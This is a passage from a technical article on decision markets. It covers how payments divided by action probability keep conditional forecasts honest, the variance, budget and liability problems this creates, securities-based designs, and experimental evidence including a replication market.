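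The zero slopes also mean that the decision maker can exclude an action only at the forecast where G is lowest in that row, which is where an honest forecaster expects to earn least. In Chen and Kash's example this forecast is certain failure, so the decision maker can exclude an action they would want to avoid. For the usual quadratic score with two outcomes it is a 50% chance of success, so the decision maker could exclude an action with that chance but not one that is certain to fail. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception will be useful in practice. Chen and Kash's example supports them, because the decision maker must still give an action a positive probability if the forecaster gives it even a 1% chance of success.

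### A general theory of truthful reports

The need for zero slopes is not peculiar to forecasting. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, consider anyone who has private information t, reports t′ and receives a payoff that depends on both. They assume only that, for a fixed report, the payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the components of t. They prove that honesty is always a best report exactly when the payoff has the form

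G(t′) + G′(t′)·(t − t′)

for some convex function G, where the dot stands for multiplying component by component and adding up. This is again the height of a flat surface that touches a convex function at the report.

In ordinary forecasting, t is a probability distribution and the payoff is an expected score. In an auction, t is what a bidder would pay for each item, and the slopes are the items the bidder receives. A conditional forecast fits neither description, because it contains several distributions, only one of which the decision maker can test, and doesn't reveal the forecaster's preferences. Chen and Kash therefore had to prove their characterization from scratch. But the general theorem does apply, because the forecaster's expected payment is a weighted sum of the entries in the table they believe. Frongillo and Kash use the theorem to derive the single-forecaster formula in a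 few lines. The slopes for an action with probability zero are zero because beliefs about that action have no weight in the sum.

Auctions also show why zero slopes are often harmless outside conditional forecasting. A losing bidder's payoff doesn't depend on how much they wanted the item, so people who value it at $10 and $20 may be equally content with the same losing bid. The seller usually doesn't need to know the difference, but someone who asks for a conditional forecast wants to know whether the rejected action had a 10% or a 20% chance of success.

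Limiting the beliefs that forecasters might hold does little to widen the choice of payments. Even if they only ever thought in whole percentages, for instance, having fewer beliefs to tell apart would not allow new formulas. Frongillo and Kash show that any payment that makes honesty best for a limited set of beliefs still comes from a convex function defined on all the averages of those beliefs.

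### What excluding an action loses

A decision maker who excludes an action can still give the forecaster good incentives when forecasting the others. To describe what is lost, Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has a positive probability once the forecast is made. It is counterfactually correct if it is right about every action that then has probability zero, which means giving the probabilities of the outcomes that would follow if somebody imposed that action. A correct forecast is both. When the decision rule has full support, no action has probability zero, so an observationally correct forecast is correct.

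The forecast itself can help determine which actions fall into which group, so a forecaster can be observationally correct by keeping the decision maker from taking the actions about which the forecast is wrong. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, success has a 50% chance after one action and a 25% chance after another, and the decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast. Like the lone forecaster who steered the company to solar, a forecaster paid by the Brier score gains from steering the decision maker to the more predictable action. The forecaster can do this by reporting 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse one.

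This false forecast is observationally correct. If the decision maker faced the same choice a thousand times, the worse action would succeed about a quarter of the time, as forecast, and the forecaster's record would look excellent. Yet the decision maker would get only half as many successes as the better action would have produced. The outcomes can't reveal the error, because the decision maker never takes the better action.

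The Brier score makes the false report here more profitable than the honest one. Other payments remove that profit and still give the forecaster a strict reason to be honest about the action taken. But Othman and Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no payment can give the forecaster a strict reason to forecast the rejected actions correctly. Those forecasts most need to be right, because they are the reason for rejecting the actions.

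## How large and variable the payments become

Dividing by the probability of the action leaves the expected payment unchanged, but it makes the rare payments for an unlikely action large. Someone has to be able to pay these sums, which limits how rarely a decision maker can take the actions that look worst.

### The variance of the payment

Let s be a forecaster's undivided net score and d(a) the probability of action a, so that the payment is s/d(a). Write E[s | a] for the average of s over the outcomes of action a, according to the forecaster's belief. As before, the expected payment is the sum of E[s | a] over the actions. The squared payment has d(a)² in its divisor, and the chance of the draw cancels only one of the two factors. Therefore

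Variance = Σ E[s² | a] / d(a) − (Σ E[s | a])²

In the running example, the last forecaster lowers the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves the wind forecast unchanged. Let d be the probability that the company chooses solar. Before division by d, the net score is −2/3 if the company chooses solar and makes a profit, +2/3 if it chooses solar and makes a loss, and zero if it chooses wind. The square of this score is 4/9 whenever the company chooses solar, so the variance of the score after division by d is (4/9)/d − (2/9)².

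| Probability of solar | Payment if the company takes solar | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.67 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | ±6.7 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | ±67 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | ±667 | 0.22 | 21 |

The first row shows an ordinary prediction market. In the last row, the forecaster earns nothing 999 times in a thousand. Even when the company chooses solar, a forecaster whose belief is correct has a one-in-three chance of owing 667.

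It would take a long time to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one by such payments. If the forecaster made the same correction in many independent decisions, the standard deviation of the average payment would fall to the size of the expected payment after 9/d − 1 decisions. That is 8 decisions in an ordinary market, 89 when solar has a probability of 0.1, and 8,999 when it has a probability of 0.001.

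A decision maker who is willing to experiment has the same problem when there are many actions. The probabilities add up to one, so among a hundred actions at least one has a probability of 0.01 or less.

### Other payment rules

The characterization of strictly proper payments shows that no cleverer formula avoids the problem. Under any such formula, the payments for two outcomes w and v of the same action a differ by

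[G′(P)(a, w) − G′(P)(a, v)] / d(a)

where P is the report and G′(P) is its table of slopes. The numerator doesn't depend on the probability of the action, so halving that probability doubles the difference. If the numerator were zero for every pair of outcomes, the payment would ignore what happened after the action, and the forecaster would have no reason to forecast it correctly.

The decision maker can move all the payments for an action up or down together, but can't bring them closer. For the solar correction under the quadratic score, the two payments must be (4/3)/d apart, so at least one must have magnitude (2/3)/d or more. Simple division achieves this minimum. Baselines, which change the payments by amounts that depend only on the action, can reduce the variance at d = 0.1 from 4.40 to 3.95 at best.

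### Worst-case loss

In a market, the decision maker's total payment doesn't grow with the number of traders, because all but the first and last scores cancel when the traders' net scores are added up. The decision maker pays the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's, divided by the probability of the action taken.

The company can still owe a very large amount if that probability is small. Chen and colleagues (2011) state as a corollary that the worst-case loss is unbounded if the decision rule allows the probability of some action to come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the company gives solar a probability equal to a tenth of its forecast chance of a profit. If the market opened at 2/3 and closes at 1%, solar has a probability of 0.001, and the company owes about 889 if it chooses solar and makes a loss. If the market closes at 0.1%, it owes about 8,889. The amount owed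 has no upper limit as the closing forecast approaches zero, even though every positive forecast gives solar a positive probability.

The corollary needs a qualification, because the bill can stay bounded if the probability of solar approaches zero only as the final solar forecast approaches the opening one. In that case, the difference between the two forecasts' scores also approaches zero. The simplest safeguard is to set a minimum probability for every action. If that minimum is e, and the payment before division by the action's probability is never more than L, no payment can exceed L/e.

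### The price of a smaller risk

With a lower floor, the decision maker takes bad actions less often but may have to make larger payments. If an action is worse than the favoured one by an amount D, taking it with probability e gives an expected loss of eD. The product of this loss and the largest payment, L/e, is DL for any e. Lowering e to reduce the expected loss by a factor of ten therefore makes the largest payment ten times larger.

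For example, suppose that choosing the wrong energy source costs the company $1 million, and that the company pays a single forecaster $1,000 per point of the quadratic score. The score is at most one point, so L is $1,000.

| Exploration probability | Expected cost of exploring | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

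The expected payment to the forecaster is the same in every row, so a risk-neutral company with unlimited funds would choose the smallest e it could. A real company has to hold a reserve that covers the largest payment. If holding the reserve costs 5% of its size, the total cost is eD + 0.05L/e, which is lowest when e is the square root of 0.05L/D, or about 0.007. The company then expects to lose about $7,100 from exploring and spends the same amount on holding a reserve of about $141,000.

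These sums become unaffordable if an action could be catastrophic. Suppose a third option would cost the company $10 billion. Taking it with probability 0.001 would cost $10 million in expectation. Reducing that expected cost to $10,000 would require a probability of one in a million, which would raise the largest payment to $1 billion. Paying one cent per point instead of $1,000 would reduce the largest payment to $10,000, but few people would study an energy project for so little money.

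The company would do better to remove such an option before asking for forecasts, because it loses the guarantee of honest reporting if it runs a market and then drops the options that look catastrophic. But removing the option beforehand means the company has to recognize the danger without the forecasters' help.

### Fitting the probabilities to a budget

A decision maker with a fixed budget can calculate how small each probability may be. Chen and colleagues propose a rule for this called approx-max, because it approximates always taking the best-looking action. It works as follows, after the market has closed:

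1. For each action, find the outcome for which the final forecast's undivided score exceeds the opening forecast's by the most. This is the most that the decision maker would owe for that action before division.
2. Divide this amount by the budget. The result is the smallest probability at which the payment for that action stays within the budget.
3. Add up these minimum probabilities. If the sum is below one, give what is left to the most preferred action.

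Suppose the company pays $1,000 per point and the solar forecast falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the wind forecast rises from 2/5 to 1/2. Before dividing by the probability of the decision, the company would owe at most $667 if it took solar and $220 if it took wind. With a budget of $10,000, the minimum probabilities are 0.067 for solar and 0.022 for wind. Wind looks better, so it also gets the remaining 0.911, for a total probability of 0.933. The largest possible payment is $10,000, which the company would owe if it took solar and made a loss.

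With a budget of $800, the minimum probabilities are 0.83 for solar and 0.275 for wind. These add up to more than one, so no decision rule fits the budget. A budget of $900 is just enough, but the minimum for solar is then 0.74. The company would have to take the worse action about three times out of four, because the market's forecast has changed most for solar and the company may owe most there. It needs a budget of more than $1,333 to choose wind more often than solar.

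The company has to set its budget before it knows the final forecast. Under the quadratic score, the most it could owe before division is $889 for solar and $720 for wind, so a budget of $1,609 ensures that some rule will always fit. If both forecasts opened at 50%, $1,000 would be enough.

The rule also needs a floor, because an action's minimum probability is zero when its final forecast equals its initial one. If nobody revises the solar forecast and wind looks better, the formula excludes solar and removes the incentive to forecast it honestly. A small floor for unrevised rows fixes this. With that fix, approx-max also shows why the corollary on unbounded losses needs its qualification. Slight revisions can make a probability arbitrarily small, but the company never owes more than its budget.

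The budget does not limit what individual traders may owe. Suppose one trader lowers the forecast for solar from 2/3 to 1/3, another raises it back to 2/3, and the company gives solar a floor probability of 0.01 of being chosen. If the company chooses solar and makes a loss, it owes nothing overall, but the first trader is due $66,667 and the second owes the same amount.

### Capping the payments

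The decision maker could cap the payments, but this would also limit the forecaster's incentive to be accurate. If an action has probability e, the forecast for it affects the forecaster's expected payment only through the payments made after that action, each weighted by e. If those payments all lie between zero and M, an error in the forecast can lower the expected payment by at most Me. If they lie between −M and M, the limit is 2Me, which is $20 for a cap of $10,000 and a probability of 0.001.

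Capping an existing score also distorts the forecast. Suppose the company pays $1,000 per point, divides by 0.001 and then caps every payment at plus or minus $10,000. The last forecaster still believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit, against a standing forecast of 2/3. An honest report reaches the cap whether or not solar makes a profit, and its expected payment is $3.33. The forecaster can expect the most, $4.99, by reporting about 66.3%.

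This happens because a small reduction from 2/3 earns about twice as much after a loss as it costs after a profit. At 66.3%, the possible gain has already reached the cap, while the possible cost is only about $5,000. Lowering the forecast further would only increase the possible cost. The cap therefore gives a forecaster who strongly disagrees with the market a reason to lower the forecast by less than half a percentage point.

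The decision maker can avoid this distortion by reducing the value of a point until no payment can exceed the cap. A net quadratic score ranges from −2 to 2, so with the same probability and cap a point can be worth at most $5. Honest reporting again maximizes the expected payment, but correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 now earns only $1.11 in expectation. A forecaster who has the right probability for solar but reports one that is ten percentage points off loses ten cents in expectation.

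### Paying only for exploratory draws

Another way to keep payments small is to separate exploration from the ordinary decision. The following scheme is derived from the formulas above, not from a published theorem. With probability 0.1, the company ignores the forecasts and tosses a fair coin to choose between solar and wind. Otherwise it chooses however it likes. It pays forecasters only when it tosses the coin, and it does not divide their scores by any probability.

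Each action has a fixed chance of 0.05 of arising from the coin toss. A forecaster's expected payment is therefore

0.05 × Σ Q(a, w) S(P(a), w)

Forecasters can't change the 0.05, so they gain nothing by steering the company, and their only best strategy is to report honestly. The solar correction never pays or costs more than $667.

But its expected payment is only $11, compared with $222 under the inverse-probability score. To raise that to $222, the company would have to multiply all payments by 20, making the largest payment for the solar correction $13,333. The inverse-probability score would give the same largest payment if the company favoured wind, because solar would then have a total probability of 0.05.

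For wind, the scheme is worse than the inverse-probability score. The company chooses wind with a total probability of 0.95, so under the inverse-probability score it would make wind payments nearly every time and multiply them by only 1.05. Under the scheme, it discards most of its evidence about wind and multiplies the remaining payments by 20. In return, the company can make its ordinary decisions however it likes, without calculating their probabilities.

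### Risk-averse forecasters

All the incentives so far assume that forecasters are risk-neutral. Discussing a single adviser, Chen and colleagues (2014) defend this assumption as reasonable if the possible reward is relatively small. But dividing by a small probability makes the reward large.

A risk-averse forecaster values each extra dollar less than the one before, so the probabilities no longer cancel. A chance d of receiving s/d is worth d × u(s/d), where u measures how much the forecaster values a sum of money, and this product depends on d. The forecaster then has a reason to bet less by reporting something closer to the standing forecast.

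The size of the distortion can be calculated for a trader who would narrowly refuse a coin toss to win $50,000 or lose $25,000. (The calculation uses the utility function −exp(−x/50,000) for a payment of x dollars.) The trader believes that solar has a 33% chance of a profit, the standing forecast is 67%, and a point is worth $1,000. If the trader expects solar to have the following probabilities whatever they report, their best reports are:

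| Probability of solar | Best report for solar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 65% |

In an ordinary prediction market, this trader is almost perfectly honest. When solar is very unlikely, the trader hardly corrects the forecast at all.

Risk aversion also restores the incentive to steer the decision. Suppose the company takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 0.9, and the wind forecast is 40%. The trader can honestly report 33% for solar, in which case the company chooses solar with probability 0.1, or falsely report 41%, which raises that probability to 0.9. The honest report has the higher expected payment, $222 against $210. But its payments vary so much that the trader values it the same as a guaranteed $179, compared with $208 for the false report. The trader therefore prefers to lie, even though the company divides every score by the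 correct probability.

### Forecasters who cannot pay

Limited liability, which caps how much anyone can lose, pushes reports in the opposite direction. Suppose a risk-neutral trader has only $5,000 and solar is chosen with probability 0.01. If solar is chosen, an honest correction from 2/3 to 1/3 wins $66,667 if it makes a loss. If it makes a profit, the trader owes $66,667 but can pay only $5,000. The trader's expected payment is $428.

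The trader does better by claiming that solar is certain to make a loss. This raises the possible win to $88,889 without raising what the trader can actually lose, so the expected payment is $576. If the trader had to pay losses in full, the exaggeration would earn nothing in expectation. Even a trader who agrees with the standing forecast of 2/3 can expect $263 from the same false report.

The market could require each trader to deposit the most they might owe, but a trader who claims that solar is certain to fail would then have to deposit about $178,000. Selling forecasts as securities can shift these obligations between the traders and the decision maker, but it doesn't eliminate them.

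A single forecaster is easier to protect from losses than the traders in a market. The quadratic score is never below −1, so if the company adds one point to it before dividing by the action's probability, the forecaster will never owe anything. At $1,000 per point, this adds $1,000 to the expected bill for each action, however small its probability. A market would have to make a similar payment to every trader, and people with no information would join to collect it.

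### Paying in lottery tickets

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposes a payment that works whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. The forecaster can win one fixed prize, and a better score increases the chance of winning it. For a single event, the experimenter squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenter then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared difference is smaller than that number.

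The forecaster wins a prize with probability one minus the squared error, so reporting honestly gives the best overall chance of winning. The only possible results are the prize or nothing, and anyone who prefers the prize wants the highest chance of getting it. The error must be limited so that the probability never falls below zero.

The same idea can be combined with division for a single forecaster. Let e be the floor under the action probabilities and d(a) the probability of the action taken. The forecaster wins the prize with probability

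(e / d(a)) × (1 − squared error)

which can't exceed one, because d(a) is at least e. The d(a) cancels as before, so even a risk-averse forecaster has no reason to steer the decision. The forecaster also never has to pay anything, which removes the problem of limited liability.

But the prize caps the payment, so the earlier limit still applies. With a prize of $10,000 and a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit but reports 2/3 lowers their chance of winning by 1/9,000. That is an expected loss of $1.11, the same as with the scaled-down score. To make the error cost $222, the prize would have to be $2 million. Lottery tickets therefore keep large prizes compatible with honesty, but they don't reduce the size of the prize needed. They also suit a market poorly, because each trader would need a separate chance at a prize and the cost would grow with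 the number of traders.

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people respond to lottery tickets as the theory predicts. Hossain and Okui told students at Hokkaido University how many balls of each colour an urn contained and asked for the chance of drawing certain colours, so the correct answers were known. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 10 percentage points under the lottery rule and 13 under the quadratic score. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the quadratic score but not under the lottery rule. Hossain and Okui contrast their results with a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink, in which lottery payments brought people's behaviour no closer to risk neutrality and did worse than money.

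Later evidence is less favourable. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report that chance back. They told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. Students who also saw how each possible report would affect their chance of winning gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not. The false reports in the first group tended towards 50%, and the students' measured risk aversion did not explain this.

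One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected. An honest report of 80% gives a 96% chance if the urn is red and only 36% if it is blue. The overall chance is higher with the honest report, at 84%, but some people may prefer the safer-looking choice. Small errors also cost very little, since reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents.

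*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the same data, confirms the bias towards the centre. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a separate comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, who found that such payments, despite their theoretical advantages, do not always produce better data than just asking people what they think.

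These experiments involved small prizes and events that nobody had to study, so professional forecasters with more at stake might behave differently. Decision makers who use the lottery rule could at least tell forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance and give the detailed numbers only to those who ask, as Danz and colleagues did in their more successful version. But rare actions weaken the incentive further. With the same $8 prize and a floor of 0.001, the error that cost eight cents in the laboratory would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

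## Running the mechanism as a securities market

Most people who trade in prediction markets buy securities instead of reporting probabilities. A security might pay $1 if a project makes a profit, and the price at which a trader stops buying it shows how likely they think a profit is. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer show how to run a decision market with such securities. Traders have the same expected payments as under the inverse-probability score, but the possible losses fall on different people.

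### From scores to prices

Traders buy from and sell to an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade. It sets prices with a cost function C(q), where q lists how many securities it has sold on each outcome. A trader whose purchases change the list from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of a security is the slope of C, which is the cost per security of buying a tiny amount more. The prices of all the outcomes add up to $1.

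For two outcomes, Wang and Pfeiffer use the function

C(q) = ln((exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)) / 2)

which gives the first security a price of exp(q₁) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)). Both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who buys two securities that pay on a profit spends $1.43 and raises their price to 88 cents. If the project makes a profit, the trader collects $2 and is $0.57 ahead. Otherwise the trader has lost $1.43.

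A scoring rule would have paid the same amounts. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Raising the forecast from 50% to 88% therefore has a net score of ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 after a profit and ln(0.12/0.5) = −1.43 after a loss. In general, the score and the cost function are linked by

S(p, w) = q(w) − C(q)

where p is the list of prices. Wang and Pfeiffer cite a proof by Yiling Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan that every strictly proper score has a matching cost function. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader therefore does best to buy until the prices match their beliefs.

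### Securities that pay 1/d

A decision market needs one such market for each action, and a security in it pays only if the company takes that action and the named outcome follows. Suppose a trader thinks solar would have a 60% chance of making a profit, but the company has a 10% chance of choosing it. If the solar-profit security paid $1, the trader would value it at 6 cents, and its price would depend heavily on how likely the company was to choose solar. If it pays $10, the trader values it at 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = 60 cents, which matches the 60% conditional forecast the company wants.

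Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a payout of 1/d(a) always has this effect. Let x(a, w) be the number of securities a trader buys on outcome w of action a, and let c(a) be the total the trader spends in the market for that action. If the company takes a and w follows, then

Payment = x(a, w) / d(a) − Σ c(b)

where the sum runs over every action b, because the trader has paid for all the securities whether or not they turn out to be worth anything. For a trader who believes the table Q,

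Expected payment = Σ d(a) Q(a, w) × x(a, w) / d(a) − Σ c(a)

= Σ Q(a, w) [x(a, w) − c(a)]

The second line follows because the probabilities in each row add up to one. The amount in brackets is the trader's net score in the market for action a, so the total equals the expected payment under the inverse-probability score.

No other payout would do this for every trade. If the securities for action a paid v(a), the expected payment would change by

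Σ (d(a)v(a) − 1) Q(a, w) x(a, w)

For a trader who buys in only one market, this is zero only if v(a) = 1/d(a).

Traders don't know d(a) when they buy, but as with the inverse-probability score, they don't need to.

### The added lottery

This mechanism has the same expected payments as Hanson's voided markets, but the actual payments differ. In Hanson's markets, traders get their money back if the company doesn't take the action they bet on. In this mechanism they lose it, and in return the securities for the action taken pay more.

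Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two actions, which can again be solar and wind. Both markets open at 50%. A trader buys two solar-profit securities for $1.43 and one wind-loss security for $0.62, which moves the forecast chances of a profit to 88% for solar and 27% for wind. Suppose those are the trader's true beliefs and the company then takes solar with probability 0.9. In dollars, the trader's payments are:

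| Action and outcome | Probability | With securities | With the inverse-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, profit | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Solar, loss | 0.11 | −2.05 | −1.59 |
| Wind, profit | 0.03 | −2.05 | −6.20 |
| Wind, loss | 0.07 | 7.95 | 3.80 |
| Expected payment | | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With securities, the trader gets $0.46 less whenever the company takes solar and $4.15 more whenever it takes wind. The outcome makes no difference to these amounts. If the company takes action a, the difference is

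c(a) / d(a) − Σ c(b)

The trader in effect receives the inverse-probability score and holds a lottery ticket for each action. The ticket for action a costs c(a) and pays c(a)/d(a) if the company draws that action, so its expected profit is zero. The lottery works like a baseline. In this example, it reduces the trader's maximum loss but raises the standard deviation from $1.58 to $2.24.

### Who can lose what

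A trader who only buys securities can't lose more than the purchase price, here $2.05. The company can collect this money when it sells the securities, so it never has to pursue a trader who can't pay. Under the inverse-probability score, the same trader could owe $6.20, or $62 if the company gave wind a probability of 0.01.

Buying securities never exposes a trader to a larger loss than the score would. For a trader who buys no more than a forecast requires, the worst loss under the score is the largest of the amounts c(a)/d(a). Their average, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the total cost of the securities, so the largest is at least that total.

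The company takes on more risk in exchange. In the example, the most it can lose rises from $3.80 to $7.95. More seriously, as Wang and Pfeiffer point out, it can't know in advance how large a reserve it needs.

A bundle contains one security on each outcome of an action. In an ordinary prediction market, a bundle costs $1 and always pays $1, so there is no point in buying one. In the decision market it also costs $1, but it pays $1/d(a) if the company takes action a, where d(a) is the probability of taking that action, and nothing otherwise. If the company chooses wind with probability 0.1, a trader can spend $100 on a hundred wind bundles and have a one-in-ten chance of collecting $1,000. The purchase doesn't change prices, so it gives the company no information about wind, but it could still cost the company $900. A trader who likes to gamble could buy ten thousand bundles and expose the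 company to a $90,000 loss.

Refusing to sell bundles would not solve the problem, because traders who disagree together buy the equivalent of bundles. Suppose one trader buys two wind-profit securities and another buys two wind-loss securities. The price returns to 50 cents, and the company has taken in $2. If it chooses wind, it owes one of the two traders $20, whether or not wind makes a profit. Under the inverse-probability score, the two traders' payments would cancel.

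A minimum probability for every action limits what each security can pay, but not how many securities the company may have to sell. It therefore doesn't limit the company's loss, although it did for the quadratic score.

### Moving the risk around

Buying or selling bundles can also help share the risk, because it changes who bears the losses without changing the forecast. A trader can therefore report the same forecast through many different trades. For instance, buying three solar-profit securities and one solar-loss security moves the price exactly as far as buying two solar-profit securities, since the extra purchases form a bundle. Wang and Pfeiffer use the term "standardized trade" for the cheapest version that involves no selling.

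Suppose first that the trader makes the standardized trade and recovers its full cost by selling 1.43 solar bundles and 0.62 wind bundles. Selling securities one doesn't own is known as short selling, and it brings back the obligations that buying had removed. If the company takes solar, the trader owes $1.43/0.9 on the solar bundles, and if it takes wind, $0.62/0.1 on the wind bundles. The trader's final payments are exactly those of the inverse-probability score, including the possible loss of $6.20.

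The company can go further and let traders sell but not buy. To report the same forecast, the trader sells two solar-loss securities and one wind-profit security, and the company pays $0.95 for them before it draws an action. The trader then owes nothing if solar makes a profit or wind makes a loss, $2/0.9 if solar makes a loss, and $1/0.1 if wind makes a profit. Wang and Pfeiffer describe this design as free of liability for the market's creator, because the company owes nothing after it draws an action.

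The company can also calculate in advance a limit on the amount it pays. With two actions and both markets opening at 50%, the limit is 2 ln 2, or $1.39. However, this calculation treats all the trading as a single move from the opening forecast to the final one. If one trader sells two wind-loss securities and another then sells two wind-profit securities, the company has paid $2 and the forecast is back where it began. If the company chooses solar, it recovers none of that money. More disagreement could cost it any amount of cash, although on average it recovers what it spends on such pairs. A company using this design should therefore set a budget and stop trading when the budget runs out. It must also make sure that the traders can pay. If an action can have a probability as low as 0.01, each security sold on it requires a deposit of $100.

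An outside insurer can protect both sides. Traders again only buy, and the insurer sells bundles to the company. In the example, traders hold at most two securities on any solar outcome and one on any wind outcome, so the insurer sells two solar bundles and one wind bundle for $3. If the company takes wind, the insurer owes it $10, which covers anything the company may owe the trader. The company can't lose more than $0.95, whatever the probability of wind. The limit of $1.39 also holds here however much the traders disagree, because the insurer covers the bundles they create.

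The table gives each party's largest possible loss in dollars. The first figure is for a wind probability of 0.1 and the second for 0.01.

| Arrangement | Trader | Company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability score | 6.20 / 62 | 3.80 / 38 | none |
| Traders only buy | 2.05 / 2.05 | 7.95 / 98 | none |
| Traders only sell | 9.05 / 99 | 0.95 / 0.95 | none |
| Traders only buy, with an insurer | 2.05 / 2.05 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 7.00 / 97 |

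In every row, someone's possible loss rises about tenfold when the probability of wind falls to a tenth. The insurer is well placed to carry this risk because its payments depend only on which action the company draws, so it needs no opinion about energy. It could also insure many unrelated decisions at once. Wang and Pfeiffer expect a real insurer to charge a fee, which a company might gladly pay to take its worst-looking actions less often.

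### A decision market for replications

Scientific replication suits this mechanism unusually well. Researchers can't afford to repeat every published experiment, but they would like a forecast of whether each result would hold up. Choosing some experiments at random does little harm, since repeating an unpromising one only wastes some money. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed a decision market for this purpose. In the simplest version, every study would have a 5% chance of being selected for replication, and traders' payoffs on a selected study would be multiplied by 20.

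Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, ran such a market on 41 social science experiments. The experiments had all appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018 and recruited their subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each experiment, traders bet on whether a new attempt would find an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05.

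The market ran for two weeks in November 2021. An automated market maker with a logarithmic score opened every price at 0.50. The 162 active traders all had a doctorate or were studying for one. Each received 100 tokens worth $50, and together they made 4,412 trades. They knew in advance that the research teams would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17.

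As in the theory, a correct security paid one token divided by the study's chance of being repeated. The final prices made 24 studies certain to be repeated, so a correct security on one of them paid one token. Each of the other 17 had a 2/17 chance, so a correct security paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens if the study was drawn and nothing otherwise. The researchers repeated several studies instead of taking a single action, but the argument for division still works because each study's payout depends only on its own chance of selection.

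Because of the larger payout, moving a study in or out of the extreme groups did not change a trader's expected payment. Otherwise, traders would have had a reason to push a mid-range price towards either extreme, where the study was certain to be repeated and their securities certain to count.

The new experiments were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. Their results were:

| Group | Average final price | Replicated |
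|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest-priced | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 drawn at random | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The prices contained some information, but it is hard to tell how much from so few studies. The 95% confidence intervals for the replication rates are 52% to 98% in the top group and 10% to 65% in the bottom group. The correlation between price and result was 0.51 (p = 0.008). Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive evidence because they had decided in advance to treat a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67, partly because they were comparing studies from the two extremes.

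The test provides little evidence about whether the weighted payouts made traders honest. No comparison group traded under the same selection rule with unweighted payouts, so nobody can tell whether prices would have been worse without the weighting. The researchers also couldn't observe traders' private beliefs, and a market can predict fairly well even if some traders misreport theirs.

Before trading, the participants estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey that didn't pay for accuracy. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices, which makes large-scale manipulation unlikely. But the survey also predicted the results nearly as well as the market, with a correlation of 0.48. The market had a smaller average error, 0.35 compared with 0.42, but the difference in Brier scores was too small to distinguish from chance. Holzmeister and colleagues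 conclude that a simple poll could be a cheaper alternative. Most of these researchers probably had little reason to lie about whether other people's experiments would replicate, so this was an easy case for an unpaid survey. A poll might do much worse among forecasters who care which action the decision maker takes.

### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments can test honesty more directly, because the experimenter knows what each trader has seen and can calculate the correct forecast. In *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ElKashef (2023) knew of only two earlier decision-market experiments with human traders.

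The first experiment was in a 2016 doctoral thesis by Forsell, who had groups of six trade five securities, each covering a different range of a single quantity. He compared prediction markets with decision markets that used either a deterministic rule or a random one. According to ElKashef, both kinds of decision market forecast less accurately than the prediction markets, and the random rule did not do significantly better than the deterministic one. ElKashef suspects that the markets were too complicated for the participants.

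*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested for the manipulation that the theory predicts, using two online experiments in which people forecast the contents of urns under several decision rules. People who traded alone with an automated market maker did manipulate the forecasts. The manipulation disappeared when a second trader took part, because that trader's actions made it risky. ElKashef also reports that deterministic rules produced less noise than random ones in these experiments. This is a practical argument against randomizing, since people who don't understand a payment rule may not respond to its incentives. In the simulations of *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most learning programs missed the opportunity to manipulate under a deterministic rule and reported much as usual, though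 some learned to understate certain forecasts.

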